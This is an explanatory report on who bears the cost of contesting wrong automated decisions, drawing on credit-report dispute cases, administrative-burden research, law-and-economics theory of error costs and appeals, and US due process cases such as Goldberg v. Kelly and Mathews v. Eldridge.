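# Who Bears the Cost of Contesting an Erroneous AI Decision

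## How an automated decision is contested and what that costs

Contesting an automated decision means asking the organisation that made it, or a higher body, to review and correct it. Lenders, benefits agencies, insurers and employers use software to make decisions about people, and some of those decisions are wrong. An operator here is any organisation that uses such a system. An adverse decision is one that denies, reduces or takes away something, or that puts something damaging on a person's record. Redress means all the procedures and remedies for correcting the mistake and making good the harm. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) argues that AI regulation has concentrated on preventing harm and has neglected redress. Redress also takes money and time, which someone has to provide.

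Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit reports. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the entry lowered her credit score by roughly 85 points, and she could no longer qualify to buy the more accessible house she hoped to move into with her disabled father. The reports came from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big US credit bureaus, which compile and sell reports on people's borrowing and repayment. Americans cannot opt out of having a file with them.

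Sheppard disputed the entry with the bureaus twice. In June 2025 she complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the bureaus and forwards consumers' complaints to them. All three replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed the documents she had sent. In December she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. In January 2026 she sued all three companies. TransUnion would not discuss her case with ProPublica, but said that it cannot change an entry without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

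*Homeowner sues Mr. Cooper, credit bureaus over botched mortgage reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit in which a borrower alleges that her mortgage company and all three credit bureaus kept reporting a fully paid mortgage as derogatory, despite several disputes. This sequence of disputes followed by a lawsuit is familiar, but she needed help in a year when TransUnion and Experian had sharply cut the share of complaints they resolved in the consumer's favour.

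### The stages of a contest

During that year, Sheppard went through nearly every stage of contesting a decision. A person has to learn of the decision, understand it, gather proof, file, wait, get a review, appeal if the review goes badly, and then repair any damage the decision did in the meantime. Pi and Proctor divide the process into only four steps and add that people often don't take them in order. Sheppard went through filing, waiting and review four times before she reached a court.

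*Learning of the decision.* Sheppard had a visible entry to object to, but many people do not. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018, when university researchers published a paper about it. Hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each saw only one ordinary rejection. In both examples, which come from Pi and Proctor, the people who might have objected had no reason to do so.

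*Understanding the decision.* A credit report names the debt, so Sheppard could see what was wrong. But schools in Houston rated teachers with software from the SAS Institute, which treated its algorithm as a trade secret. Teachers who suspected that their poor ratings were mistaken could not check the calculation, and they eventually sued.

*Gathering proof and filing.* According to the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, a dispute letter should list each error with its account number, explain why it is wrong, and ask for a correction. The person should enclose copies of supporting documents and of the relevant part of the report, with the disputed items circled or highlighted. They should generally also write to the furnisher, the lender or debt collector that supplied the data. One mistake on three credit bureaus' reports can therefore take four letters, one to each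 bureau and one to the furnisher.

A dispute can also fail because of its timing. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a borrower who sued because student loan balances of more than $219,000 stayed on her credit reports after the Department of Education had found the debt eligible for discharge. She had filed all her disputes before the discharge took place, and the court dismissed her claim but let her amend it. The case shows how precisely a person may have to understand the procedure.

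A credit bureau normally has 30 days to check a disputed entry, and the entry can keep doing damage while the consumer waits. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that he could not refinance his home or car after a decade of mortgage payments disappeared from his credit file. Lenders told him he did not have enough years of credit.

*Review and appeal.* Review is worth little unless it is meaningful human review, which means reconsideration by a person with the authority, information and time to overturn the system's output. Time is often the scarcest of these. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million line items, or about 220,000 items per worker. The company says it has hired more people since, but will not say how many. A person whose review fails can turn to a regulator, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court, depending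 on the country and the kind of decision.

*Repair.* Correcting a record does not undo the losses that the error has already caused, such as a house that went to another buyer. Pi and Proctor recount how British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments, but students had already suffered distress and lost opportunities. Repair can also require more paperwork from the people affected. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million because its own coding error caused it to misreport credit scores to lenders for three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Consumers had to file a claim to receive their share, and at the end of November 2026, four years after the error, Hurley (2026) reported in *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* that they had four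 weeks left to do so.

### The costs and who can carry them

Research on public administration already has names for much of this. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide what people go through in dealing with government into three kinds of cost:

- Learning costs: finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies, and how to get it.
- Compliance costs: completing forms, providing documents, responding to officials' demands.
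- Psychological costs: stigma, stress, and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

They argue that burdens which look minor to the administrator can have dramatic effects on the person. In one survey they cite, 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large US benefit for low-paid workers, did not know it existed. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first. These figures concern claiming a benefit rather than contesting a refusal, so they don't show how many wrong decisions go unchallenged. But they do suggest that people who don't complain may still have reason to.

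The framework began with government but also applies fairly well to companies. Martin, Delaney and Doyle use it for switching insurers and returning goods as well as for welfare applications. The costs it omits are mostly financial. A person who contests a decision may also lose income or opportunities while waiting, and may need a lawyer. A person who gives up still bears the original loss, which is easy to miss because it leaves no record.

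| Cost | What it was for Sheppard | Who else could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and learning | Four rounds of disputes over much of a year | The operator, by explaining the decision and searching its own records; an adviser who knows the procedure |
| Documents and fees | Copies, certified mail, the account manager's letter | The operator or the furnisher, where it already holds the records |
| Distress | Repeated refusals that ignored her evidence | Nobody directly; the operator can only pay compensation afterwards |
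| Losses while waiting | A home she could not qualify to buy | The operator, by suspending the decision; taxpayers, where a public agency keeps paying |
| Lawyers | A suit against three companies | The operator, if it loses and the law makes it pay; a charity; a lawyer who takes the risk of not getting paid |
| Loss left after giving up | None yet, since she went to court | The operator, if it finds and corrects the error unprompted |

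The operator is often the obvious party to charge instead of the individual, but one complication is the volume of disputes. The credit bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate and that a large number come from credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries. The CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' filters for such firms also threw out legitimate concerns. Requiring an operator to review every dispute properly therefore makes it pay to review some worthless ones, but letting it screen freely shifts part of the cost back to people with real grievances.

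The operator may not have made the mistake. A furnisher may have sent the bureau bad data, or a vendor may have sold an agency bad software. Pi and Proctor discuss this as the "many hands" problem, in which several organisations contribute to an outcome and the injured person cannot tell which of them is answerable. The individual has to find that out, while an operator has a contract with its vendor and can try to recover the money from it.

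Taxpayers bear more of the cost than it might seem. They pay for courts and for many ombudsmen. A public body also runs the complaint system that Sheppard used, which gets people answers from companies and sometimes gets their problems fixed (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). When the operator is a government agency, taxpayers also pay any bill sent to it. Charities fill some of the gaps. When two consumers took an appeal against Experian to a federal court in July 2026, three of the lawyers who signed the opening brief were from the litigation arm of Public Citizen, a nonprofit (Blankingship, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for Appellants*).

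Moynihan and colleagues argue that the split of burden between the state and the individual is often a deliberate political choice, which legislators can make quietly because few people read the details of administration. They accept that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, such as keeping out people who do not qualify.

### Three rules that move the cost

Much of the argument over who pays comes down to three legal devices.

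The **burden of proof** determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. US law usually puts it on the party asking for relief. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) applied that default to parents who challenge a school district's plan for a disabled child, and rejected the argument that the district should have to justify its plan. The Department of Labor once did the reverse for sick miners and injured dock workers. Under its "true doubt" rule, a claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck that rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs*, in an opinion by O'Connor. Credit reporting law favours the consumer on paper. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires a bureau to delete or modify an entry that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that "cannot be verified". But how much a favourable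 burden of proof helps depends on how well the bureau checks, and Sheppard's bureaus said that they had verified her entry.

**Interim relief** means keeping or restoring the person's position during the dispute. A benefits agency might continue payments until an appeal is over. For Sheppard, it would have meant hiding the loan from lenders until somebody had established whose it was. The credit reporting statute has no such general rule. If the bureau's check does not resolve the dispute, the consumer may add a short statement to the file, which the bureau can limit to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it. Some people who receive interim relief turn out to be in the wrong, and the agency or lender may never recover the money.

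**Fee shifting** makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. In the United States each side normally pays its own, but the Congressional Research Service's *Awards of Attorneys' Fees by Federal Courts and Federal Agencies* (2008) counts roughly two hundred statutory exceptions, including credit reporting. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance* (2024), a company that carelessly breaks the credit reporting rules owes a successful consumer any actual damages, plus costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. For wilful violations, the statute as published on govinfo allows $100 to $1,000 even without proof of actual loss, as well as punitive damages. The lawyer or the client carries the whole risk until the consumer wins, and the rule does not help someone who gives up before going to court.

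### Why simple systems belong in the same account

Sheppard's case did not require advanced AI. A debt was in the wrong person's file, and a scoring formula turned it into a lower score. Equifax's 2022 failure was a coding error, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, averaging welfare recipients' annual income to raise debts against them. This report includes such cases because the person affected has to discover the error, object to it, prove it and wait, whether the system is a matching rule, a statistical score or a large neural network.

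The technology changes how hard some stages are. An engineer can read a set of if-then rules, but Pi and Proctor point out that a system trained on data offers no comparable list of reasons, and that training it again on the same data can produce a different model. This should raise the cost of understanding a decision and proving it wrong, but it probably has little effect on the cost of waiting or a lawyer's hourly rate. Experience with older systems is therefore a reasonable guide to most of what a contest costs, though it may well understate the cost of understanding the decision and proving it wrong.

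No single kind of evidence shows who bears the cost of contesting a decision. Economic and legal theory gives reasons for placing the cost on one party or another, and constitutional doctrine sets the minimum that a government owes. Audits and complaint data count errors and corrections, but only court records and public inquiries show in detail how an organisation came to ignore its mistakes. None of these sources captures people who never complained, so surveys and experiments are needed to find them. Redress systems that have shifted the cost to the operator provide evidence of whether this works in practice, and their record is the best benchmark for the AI laws of 2025 and 2026.

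## Economic and legal theory on who should pay for errors

Because preventing and correcting mistakes both cost money, the economic theory of procedure treats a wrong decision as one cost to weigh against others. *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) divides the costs of a legal system into error costs and direct costs. Error costs are the losses that follow when the system reaches the wrong result. Direct costs are the costs of running the system even when it makes no errors, such as the time of lawyers, judges and parties. The aim is to minimize the sum of the two. On this view, nobody should spend another dollar on procedure to prevent 99 cents' worth of error, so some errors should stand.

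Posner applied the method to people facing deportation or the loss of a licence, and asked when an agency should have to give them a trial-type hearing. The error cost is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the damage it does. If the case depends on facts that a hearing is good at establishing, and the penalty is heavy, refusing a hearing adds a lot to error costs. The agency should compare that increase with the cost of the hearing, which Posner thought would often be low. He conceded that such estimates are usually crude at best. The balancing test that the Supreme Court adopted three years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge* has much the same structure. Mashaw criticised the test in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for stressing technique over values.

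Posner's sum counts costs equally no matter who bears them, so an hour of a claimant's time counts the same as an equally valuable hour of an official's. But how costs are split still affects the total, because each party decides what to do based on its own costs.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator makes 100,000 adverse decisions, and 5,000 of them are wrong. Half of the wronged people lose $1,000 each and the other half lose $200 each. Contesting a decision costs a person $150 in time, documents and fees. Each review costs the operator $30 and has a 50% chance of correcting an error.

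Contesting costs a person $150 and gives an even chance of avoiding the loss. It is worthwhile for someone who stands to lose $1,000, because the chance is worth $500, but not for someone who stands to lose $200, because the chance is worth only $100. The 2,500 people who contest therefore spend $375,000, and the 1,250 whose reviews fail also lose $1.25 million. The 2,500 who don't contest lose $500,000. In total, individuals bear $2.125 million, and the operator bears $75,000 for its 2,500 reviews.

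Suppose the operator checks every decision beforehand, at $15 each, and catches 90% of the errors. The checks cost $1.5 million, but only 500 wrong decisions get through, and the total cost falls from $2.2 million to $1.72 million. The operator will not do this unprompted, because it would spend $1.5 million to save itself $67,500 in reviews.

If contesting is free instead, all 5,000 wronged people contest, but so do some people whose decisions were right, say 20% of the other 95,000. The operator then has to carry out 24,000 reviews.

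| Arrangement | Individuals bear | Operator bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting costs $150, review corrects half | $2,125,000 | $75,000 | $2,200,000 |
| The same, but the operator first checks every decision | $212,500 | $1,507,500 | $1,720,000 |
| Contesting is free, review corrects half | $1,500,000 | $720,000 | $2,220,000 |
| Contesting is free, review corrects 90% | $300,000 | $720,000 | $1,020,000 |
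| Contesting costs $150, review corrects 90% | $1,050,000 | $150,000 | $1,200,000 |

Making contesting free barely changes the total cost. The extra reviews cost the operator $645,000, while individuals save $375,000 in contesting costs and another $250,000 because review corrects more errors. Improving review lowers the total much more. If reviews correct 90% of errors, the total falls to $1.2 million even when each contest costs the individual $150, partly because the expected return from contesting a $200 loss is then $180, which makes it worth contesting.

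Harm here means a loss to the person, not money that passes to the operator. If an agency wrongly withholds a $1,000 benefit, it still has the $1,000, and the harm is what the person suffers without it, such as an eviction. Posner noted that anyone who wants to count undercompensation as a cost has to decide how much a dollar that failed to reach its owner counts relative to a dollar of resources used up, and that the two need not count equally. The distinction also affects incentives, because an operator that keeps what it wrongly withholds fares better from its errors than the table suggests.

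The example also assumes that making a contest free eliminates the $150 cost, as it might if the operator looked up its own records instead of asking for copies. If the person still had to do the work and the operator reimbursed them, 24,000 contests would cost another $3.6 million, more than all 5,000 errors would cost if nobody contested them.

The example leaves out a good deal else:

- Some people never learn of the decision, or can't find $150 however strong their case is.
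- Harm builds up while a person waits, and a late correction may recover little of it.
- Reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Operators also make mistakes in people's favour, which the beneficiaries have no reason to report.
- The 5,000 errors are independent of one another. In real software one fault can produce hundreds.
- There is no distress, no lawyer, no court and no taxpayer.

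### Charging whoever can prevent the error

Posner described how a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes in accidents will buy too little safety equipment, and will buy less the lower its chance of having to pay. The AI operator in the example has little interest in checking for errors for the same reason. It bears about 3% of the $2.2 million cost of its errors and their correction. If it bore the whole cost, it would pay for the checks and come out $480,000 ahead.

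Guido Calabresi's approach to accident law gives a reason for making the operator pay. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that efficiency favours putting a cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily bargain with whoever it turns out to be.

This is fairly easy to apply to a mixed-up credit file. Rebecca Sheppard could not have kept her ex-husband's loan out of her file, because she had no part in compiling it. If a furnisher or software vendor caused the fault, the operator can pass the cost on through its contract. But the operator should not always pay. An applicant who mistypes her own income could have prevented the error at no cost, and charging the lender for it would give her less reason to check the form.

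Calabresi and Melamed argue that the state makes a choice whether it shifts a loss or leaves it where it falls. On their account, a person who bears the cost of an AI system's wrong refusal does so because the law entitles the operator not to pay. Some would leave losses where they fall because shifting them is expensive. Calabresi and Melamed trace this position to Oliver Wendell Holmes and reply that, by itself, it can only justify letting the stronger party win.

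They also distinguish two ways of protecting an entitlement. Under a property rule, no one may take it without the holder's agreement. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. Damages for a wrong decision work like a liability rule because the operator can keep making mistakes as long as it pays for them, even if no one would have accepted the price beforehand. Interim relief is closer to a property rule because the person keeps the benefit or the clean record until the dispute is over.

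Making the operator pay for errors is hard because most errors are never found. In the starting case, contests correct only 1,250 of the 5,000 errors. If the operator owed the state a fixed charge for each corrected error, the charge would have to reach about $1,273, more than anyone in the example loses, before checking every decision saved the operator money. A charge on errors found also gives the operator a reason not to find them, so the operator can't safely be left to do its own reviews.

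Calabresi and Melamed allow costs to be assigned on grounds other than efficiency, including the distribution of wealth. When review corrects half of all errors, the totals for costly and free contesting are nearly identical, so the choice between them is almost entirely about who should be poorer. The operator may not end up poorer, however, because a lender can pass the cost to other borrowers through higher interest rates, and an agency can pass it to taxpayers. Spreading the loss thinly is a reasonable goal, but it is different from making the operator pay for its mistakes.

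### Appeals as a source of information

Checking every decision is expensive because 95% of the effort goes into decisions that were right. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave a reason to rely on appeals instead, which is that people who lose often know whether the decision was mistaken. If only those who were wronged appeal, the higher tribunal hears only cases where an error is likely, and society corrects errors cheaply. This would also explain why the losing party, rather than the tribunal, chooses which cases to reopen.

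The argument depends on the cost of appealing. Let *g* be what a person gains from a reversal and *c* the cost of seeking one. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision and *r* the chance that the reviewer reverses a right one. A wronged person appeals if *qg* is more than *c*, and a person whose decision was right stays away if *rg* is less than *c*. The sorting works when

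*rg* < *c* < *qg*.

In the worked example, reviewers never reverse a correct decision, so *r* is zero. For people with $1,000 at stake, a $150 cost of contesting falls between the limits of zero and $500, so only those who should contest do so. For people with $200 at stake, the upper limit is $100, so the same $150 deters everyone who should contest. The state can raise the cost, *c*, with a fee or lower it with a subsidy.

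Shavell assumed that the reviewer judges only the original case and infers nothing from the appeal itself. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, and Shavell defended his model in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). The assumption matters in practice for operators because if a reviewer granted every complaint on the reasoning that only the wronged complain, complaining would be worthwhile for everybody and would no longer distinguish people who were wronged from people who weren't.

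Appeals may also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models a decider whose preferred decision differs from the correct one and who can foresee when a litigant will appeal. The decider strays from the correct decision as far as possible without provoking an appeal. If appealing costs $150, a decision can be off by up to $150 without being appealed, and each further level of appeal adds its own cost to that margin. Cheaper appeals therefore lead to better decisions. In the simplest version of the model, the state should subsidise appeals completely, because the threat of appeal is enough to prevent errors and nobody actually appeals. When deciders are unsure who will appeal, some appeals take place and the case for a full subsidy weakens.

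This applies only imperfectly to software, because the threat of reversal can't deter a scoring formula. It might deter the people who configure the formula, if reversals cost their organisation something, and they can probably predict who will contest better than a judge can. In the worked example, nobody contests a loss below $300, because an even chance of recovering it is worth less than $150. On Shavell's reasoning, an operator that cared only about its own costs could tolerate any number of $299 errors.

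He also considers cases in which only one side can appeal, such as Social Security benefits. Claimants contest refusals but never overpayments, so their appeals give the agency a reason to avoid wrong refusals but not wrong grants. An agency that responds to appeals alone will gradually become more generous, or will leave its wrong grants unexamined and recover the money years later.

### Rights, quality control and screens

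Legal scholars disagree about how much of the work of contesting errors individuals should do. Danielle Citron, writing about automated government systems, and Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, writing about AI in both government and business, argue that individuals should have their own process for challenging decisions. US proposals have tended to favour audits and impact assessments, which detect patterns across a population. An audit can show that a system refuses too many people of one age, but it will rarely show that one woman's file contains someone else's loan, which she would recognise at once. Another argument for individual process is that anyone who exercises serious power over people owes them a hearing, whether or not it changes the result. And because software repeats its faults, one person's successful challenge can correct the same mistake for hundreds of others. People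 don't count this benefit to others when deciding whether to contest, so too few will do so unless somebody subsidises them.

The weakness of this position is that using a right takes resources. In the worked example, everyone has a right to review from the start, but half of those wronged never use it. Pi and Proctor add that the time, money and expertise required are hardest to find for people who are already disadvantaged, and that these people stay disadvantaged because the decisions against them stand.

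Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, is the best-known advocate of managing the quality of decisions instead of relying on appeals. His *How Much of What Quality?* draws on evidence from Social Security hearings, where judges' rates of granting benefits varied widely and federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials that claimants appealed to them. He thought an outsider might conclude that the system was out of control, yet the agency's own approach to quality was quite modest. Advocates of management argue that appeals are a poor guide to fixing such a system. People who appeal select themselves, so their cases are a poor basis for judging the rest, and wrong grants don't appear among them. A random sample of decisions avoids both problems. In the worked example, checking 2,000 decisions would cost $30,000 and turn up about 90 errors, which may well be enough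 to find a recurring fault.

Shavell objects that this kind of monitoring always uses resources, whereas appeals draw on what the parties already know. The more serious difficulty is that monitoring may not help people outside the sample. If their errors come from a fault that the sample exposed, management can correct them all without waiting for complaints, which no appeals system does by itself. If the errors are one-off mistakes, quality control does nothing for the people whose cases it missed. Mashaw's approach therefore works best for coding errors and bad matching rules, and worst for a wrong entry in a single file.

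Aziz Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision rather than a human one, with due process, privacy and equality built into the standard. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Human decision-makers are inconsistent and often can't accurately explain their own reasons. A wronged person wants the error removed, so she has little reason to insist on a human reviewer if a better model would remove more errors. How well human reviewers correct errors is an empirical question. The proposal also puts the cost on the operator, before anyone has been harmed.

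Calibration is measured across groups, so it doesn't guarantee that any one person's score is accurate. The formula that lowered Sheppard's score could have been perfectly calibrated and still have scored her on someone else's debt. People with a right to a good model therefore also need a right to have the correct facts put into it, and somebody has to pay to check those facts.

The remaining position is that contesting should cost something. In the free scenario, the operator spends $570,000 reviewing 19,000 correct decisions. If contesting cost $50, everyone who was wronged would still contest, but people who knew they had no case would not. Even if reviewers corrected only half of errors, the total cost would fall to $1.9 million, which is lower than when contesting is free or costs $150. The credit bureaus' complaints about credit repair firms suggest that unfounded disputes are a real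 expense, and money spent on them can't be spent on other cases.

This is a good argument for requiring a little money or time to contest a decision, but it soon fails if reviewers both uphold wrong decisions and reverse right ones. Suppose they reverse 10% of right decisions. A person with a bad case and $1,000 at stake then expects to gain $100 from contesting, the same as a person with a good case, a 50% chance of winning and $200 at stake. No fee can deter the first person without also deterring the second. Fees and time-consuming procedures also deter people who lack money or time, even when their cases are good. Shavell (2010) supports using a short preliminary review, when the chance of success is middling, to decide whether a case deserves a full one. This avoids most of the expense of hopeless cases. The operator or the court pays for the preliminary review instead of the individual,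 but its accuracy depends on the person or program conducting it.

### Who has to produce the evidence

All four positions assume that a wronged person can show what went wrong. Three papers from 2026 question this, and each distinguishes contesting a decision from having it explained.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes an explanation might serve: justifying the use of the model at all, helping a person get a better decision next time (recourse), and helping her get the last decision revoked (contesting). Developers and operators are responsible for justification and have to show that the model is reliable, but a person contesting a decision has to detect the error herself. A standard explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", is useful for next year's application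 but does little to help her discover that the lender recorded her income wrongly. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) is more precise about what makes a decision wrong. A lender wants to refuse people who will not repay. It can't know in advance who they are, so it aims to refuse anyone whose probability of repaying, given her true details, is below some threshold. In practice it uses a model's estimate of that probability, based on the details it has on file. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because her true details put her above the threshold but the model or the file put her below it. By setting a threshold, the lender accepts some mistakes about who will repay, but not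 the use of incorrect data such as a false income.

Common explanation tools, they argue, reveal only that the model goes wrong somewhere near the person's case. If an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, something is odd about the model, but her own refusal may still be correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the operator's own standards:

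- Incorrect data about the person, where the true data would change the result.
- Relevant facts that the system never considered and that would override its conclusion.
- Other models that the evidence supports equally well and that disagree about her.

The answer to Calabresi's question depends on the kind of evidence. The applicant can often supply an overlooked fact more easily than anyone else. She may recognise false data at a glance, but only if the operator shows her the file. She can't realistically train rival models, but the operator often can, because it tried out alternatives when it built the system. A rule that makes one side produce all the evidence will waste effort on at least some of it.

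Posner reached a similar conclusion about the burden of proof decades earlier. He defended the usual rule that the claimant must prove her case, arguing that shifting a loss when nobody can tell who is responsible costs money and achieves nothing. But he made an exception for evidence that the other side can produce more cheaply. For example, a pedestrian hit by a bus may be able to prove only that the defendant runs 80% of the buses on that route. If the company can find out whose bus it was as easily as she can, a court may as well let her win on the 80%, because the threat of losing will make the company produce its records. Posner cites a doctrine that courts have used in this way for a patient injured while unconscious, who can't know what happened in the operating room. A person refused by a proprietary system is in roughly the same position.

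Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, turns this into a proposal for rights to evidence. People could submit altered inputs to the system and see whether the result changes, without seeing its code and before they have to sue. The proposal rests on a list of five ways in which contesting fails:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | An unexplained rejection | Duty to explain |
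| A reason but no evidence | "Insufficient credit history", with no means of checking it | Right to test the system |
| Evidence but nowhere to take it | Removed content with no appeal | Mandatory appeal route |
| An appeal with no standards | Reviewers with unlimited discretion | Published criteria and precedents |
| Success without correction | A bureau admits an error and leaves it in the file | Duty to correct the record |

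Stewart argues that most regulation and research has focused on explanation. The list helps trace costs because a failure at any stage wastes whatever the person spent on the earlier ones. For example, someone who wins an appeal gains nothing from it if the record stays unchanged.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly accounts for the association and that a single researcher coded every case. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could state a specific, testable allegation, and no access if their claims stayed general. This rule comes close to sorting cases by strength, which could itself help produce the association.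 All six disputes with online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability. The figures fit the theory that evidence is necessary but not sufficient for success, though they can't show how many more people would win if they had it.

With testing rights, the operator would pay to build and run the service, but the individual would still have to think of the right question, run the test and interpret the result. Stewart suggests licensed representatives for high-risk decisions, which raises the question of who would pay them.

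### Quantities that only data can supply

The worked example's conclusions depend on numbers chosen for illustration. With those numbers, checking every decision beforehand lowers the total cost only if more than about 3.8% of adverse decisions are wrong. Below that rate, even an operator that bore every cost would be right not to check them all. Operators therefore need to know the error rate before they can decide whether to check, but they seldom have a reason to measure it.

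The objection that free contesting invites unfounded claims looks weak if review is both good and cheap. If a review costs $30 and reviewers correct 90% of errors, the total cost stays below the original $2.2 million until about 61% of people with correct decisions contest them, and below the cost of checking every decision until about 45% do. But good review probably costs more than $30. At 90% accuracy, and with the assumed 20% of people with correct decisions contesting them, a review could cost up to $79 before the total exceeded $2.2 million.

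Theory can't establish which people don't contest decisions. The case for appeals rests on the assumption that people are more likely to contest a decision when their case is strong and their loss is large. If contesting depends mostly on spare time, education and confidence, lower fees will bring in more of the same kind of people, and an operator that studies its complaints will learn only about the errors that affect them.

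## What constitutional due process requires, and whom it makes pay

The U.S. Constitution sets a minimum for what an operator must spend on fair decisions, but only if the operator is a government. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states, forbid taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts usually read this as requiring notice and some chance to be heard. Benefits count as property if a statute guarantees them to everyone who qualifies. The leading opinions involve caseworkers and doctors' reports rather than software, but each safeguard in them costs somebody money.

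### Who goes without money during the dispute

The central case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which 20 New York City residents challenged how officials ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first discussed it with them, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving reasons. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official, but could submit only a written statement. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent state officer, with back payments if she won. State rules called for a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but the state's side conceded that officials did not meet these deadlines.

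Everyone agreed that recipients should eventually get a hearing, but not on who should go without the money until then. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because otherwise an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone struggling to find food and rent would also find it hard to fight a bureaucracy. The Court accepted that the state would have to hold more hearings and could probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings, but said the state could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. The ruling therefore puts the cost of delay on the state, which controls how long the delay lasts. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating.

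Six years later the Court declined to extend this rule to disability insurance. Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and a bad back, had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that he appeared to have recovered. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. The agency ended his benefits, and he sued for a hearing before the cutoff. Justice Lewis Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), told courts to weigh three factors:

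- The private interest that the decision affects.
- The risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
- The government's interest, including the money and administrative work that additional safeguards would take.

Eligibility for disability insurance does not depend on need, so Powell reasoned that a person who lost it by mistake might have savings, a spouse's earnings or welfare to live on. He admitted that the hardship could be significant, since more than a year passed between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing. On the second factor, he thought most cases turned on medical reports, which a recipient could answer in writing. On the third, he expected most recipients to use every appeal if benefits continued during the appeals, and the government to recover little from those who lost. He added that the cost might "come out of the pockets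 of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited.

Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had apparently lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Under *Goldberg* the state in effect lends the recipient money during the dispute, whereas under *Mathews* the recipient in effect lends it to the state, and later repayment does not restore a lost home.

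The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of decisions appealed to a hearing were reversed, while the government put the reversal rate at 3.3%. Reviewers reversed 12.2% of all denials, but about three quarters of those reversals came at an earlier stage, which took a median of two months. Excluding them leaves 3.3%. Using 3.3% as the error rate assumes that everyone who never appealed was correctly refused, which nobody knew. Using 58.6% would overstate the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because recipients could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

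### What each safeguard moves

Notice with reasons shifts the work of finding out what happened from the recipient to the agency. The *Goldberg* Court thought that New York's letter and a personal conference with a caseworker were together probably the most effective way to notify recipients. Automation tends to remove the conference. *Unclaiming and Reblaming* (Novkov 2019) describes how Indiana hired an IBM-led group of companies to automate welfare eligibility in an overhaul that began in 2006. The system removed people for failure to cooperate without telling them what was wrong with their complicated applications, so they had to work it out themselves.

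*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) points out that a separate line of cases governs whether notice has to arrive. Under these cases, starting with *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the test is whether the government chose a method reasonably likely to reach people. A recipient can therefore bear the whole loss from a letter that never arrived, even though the agency did nothing unconstitutional.

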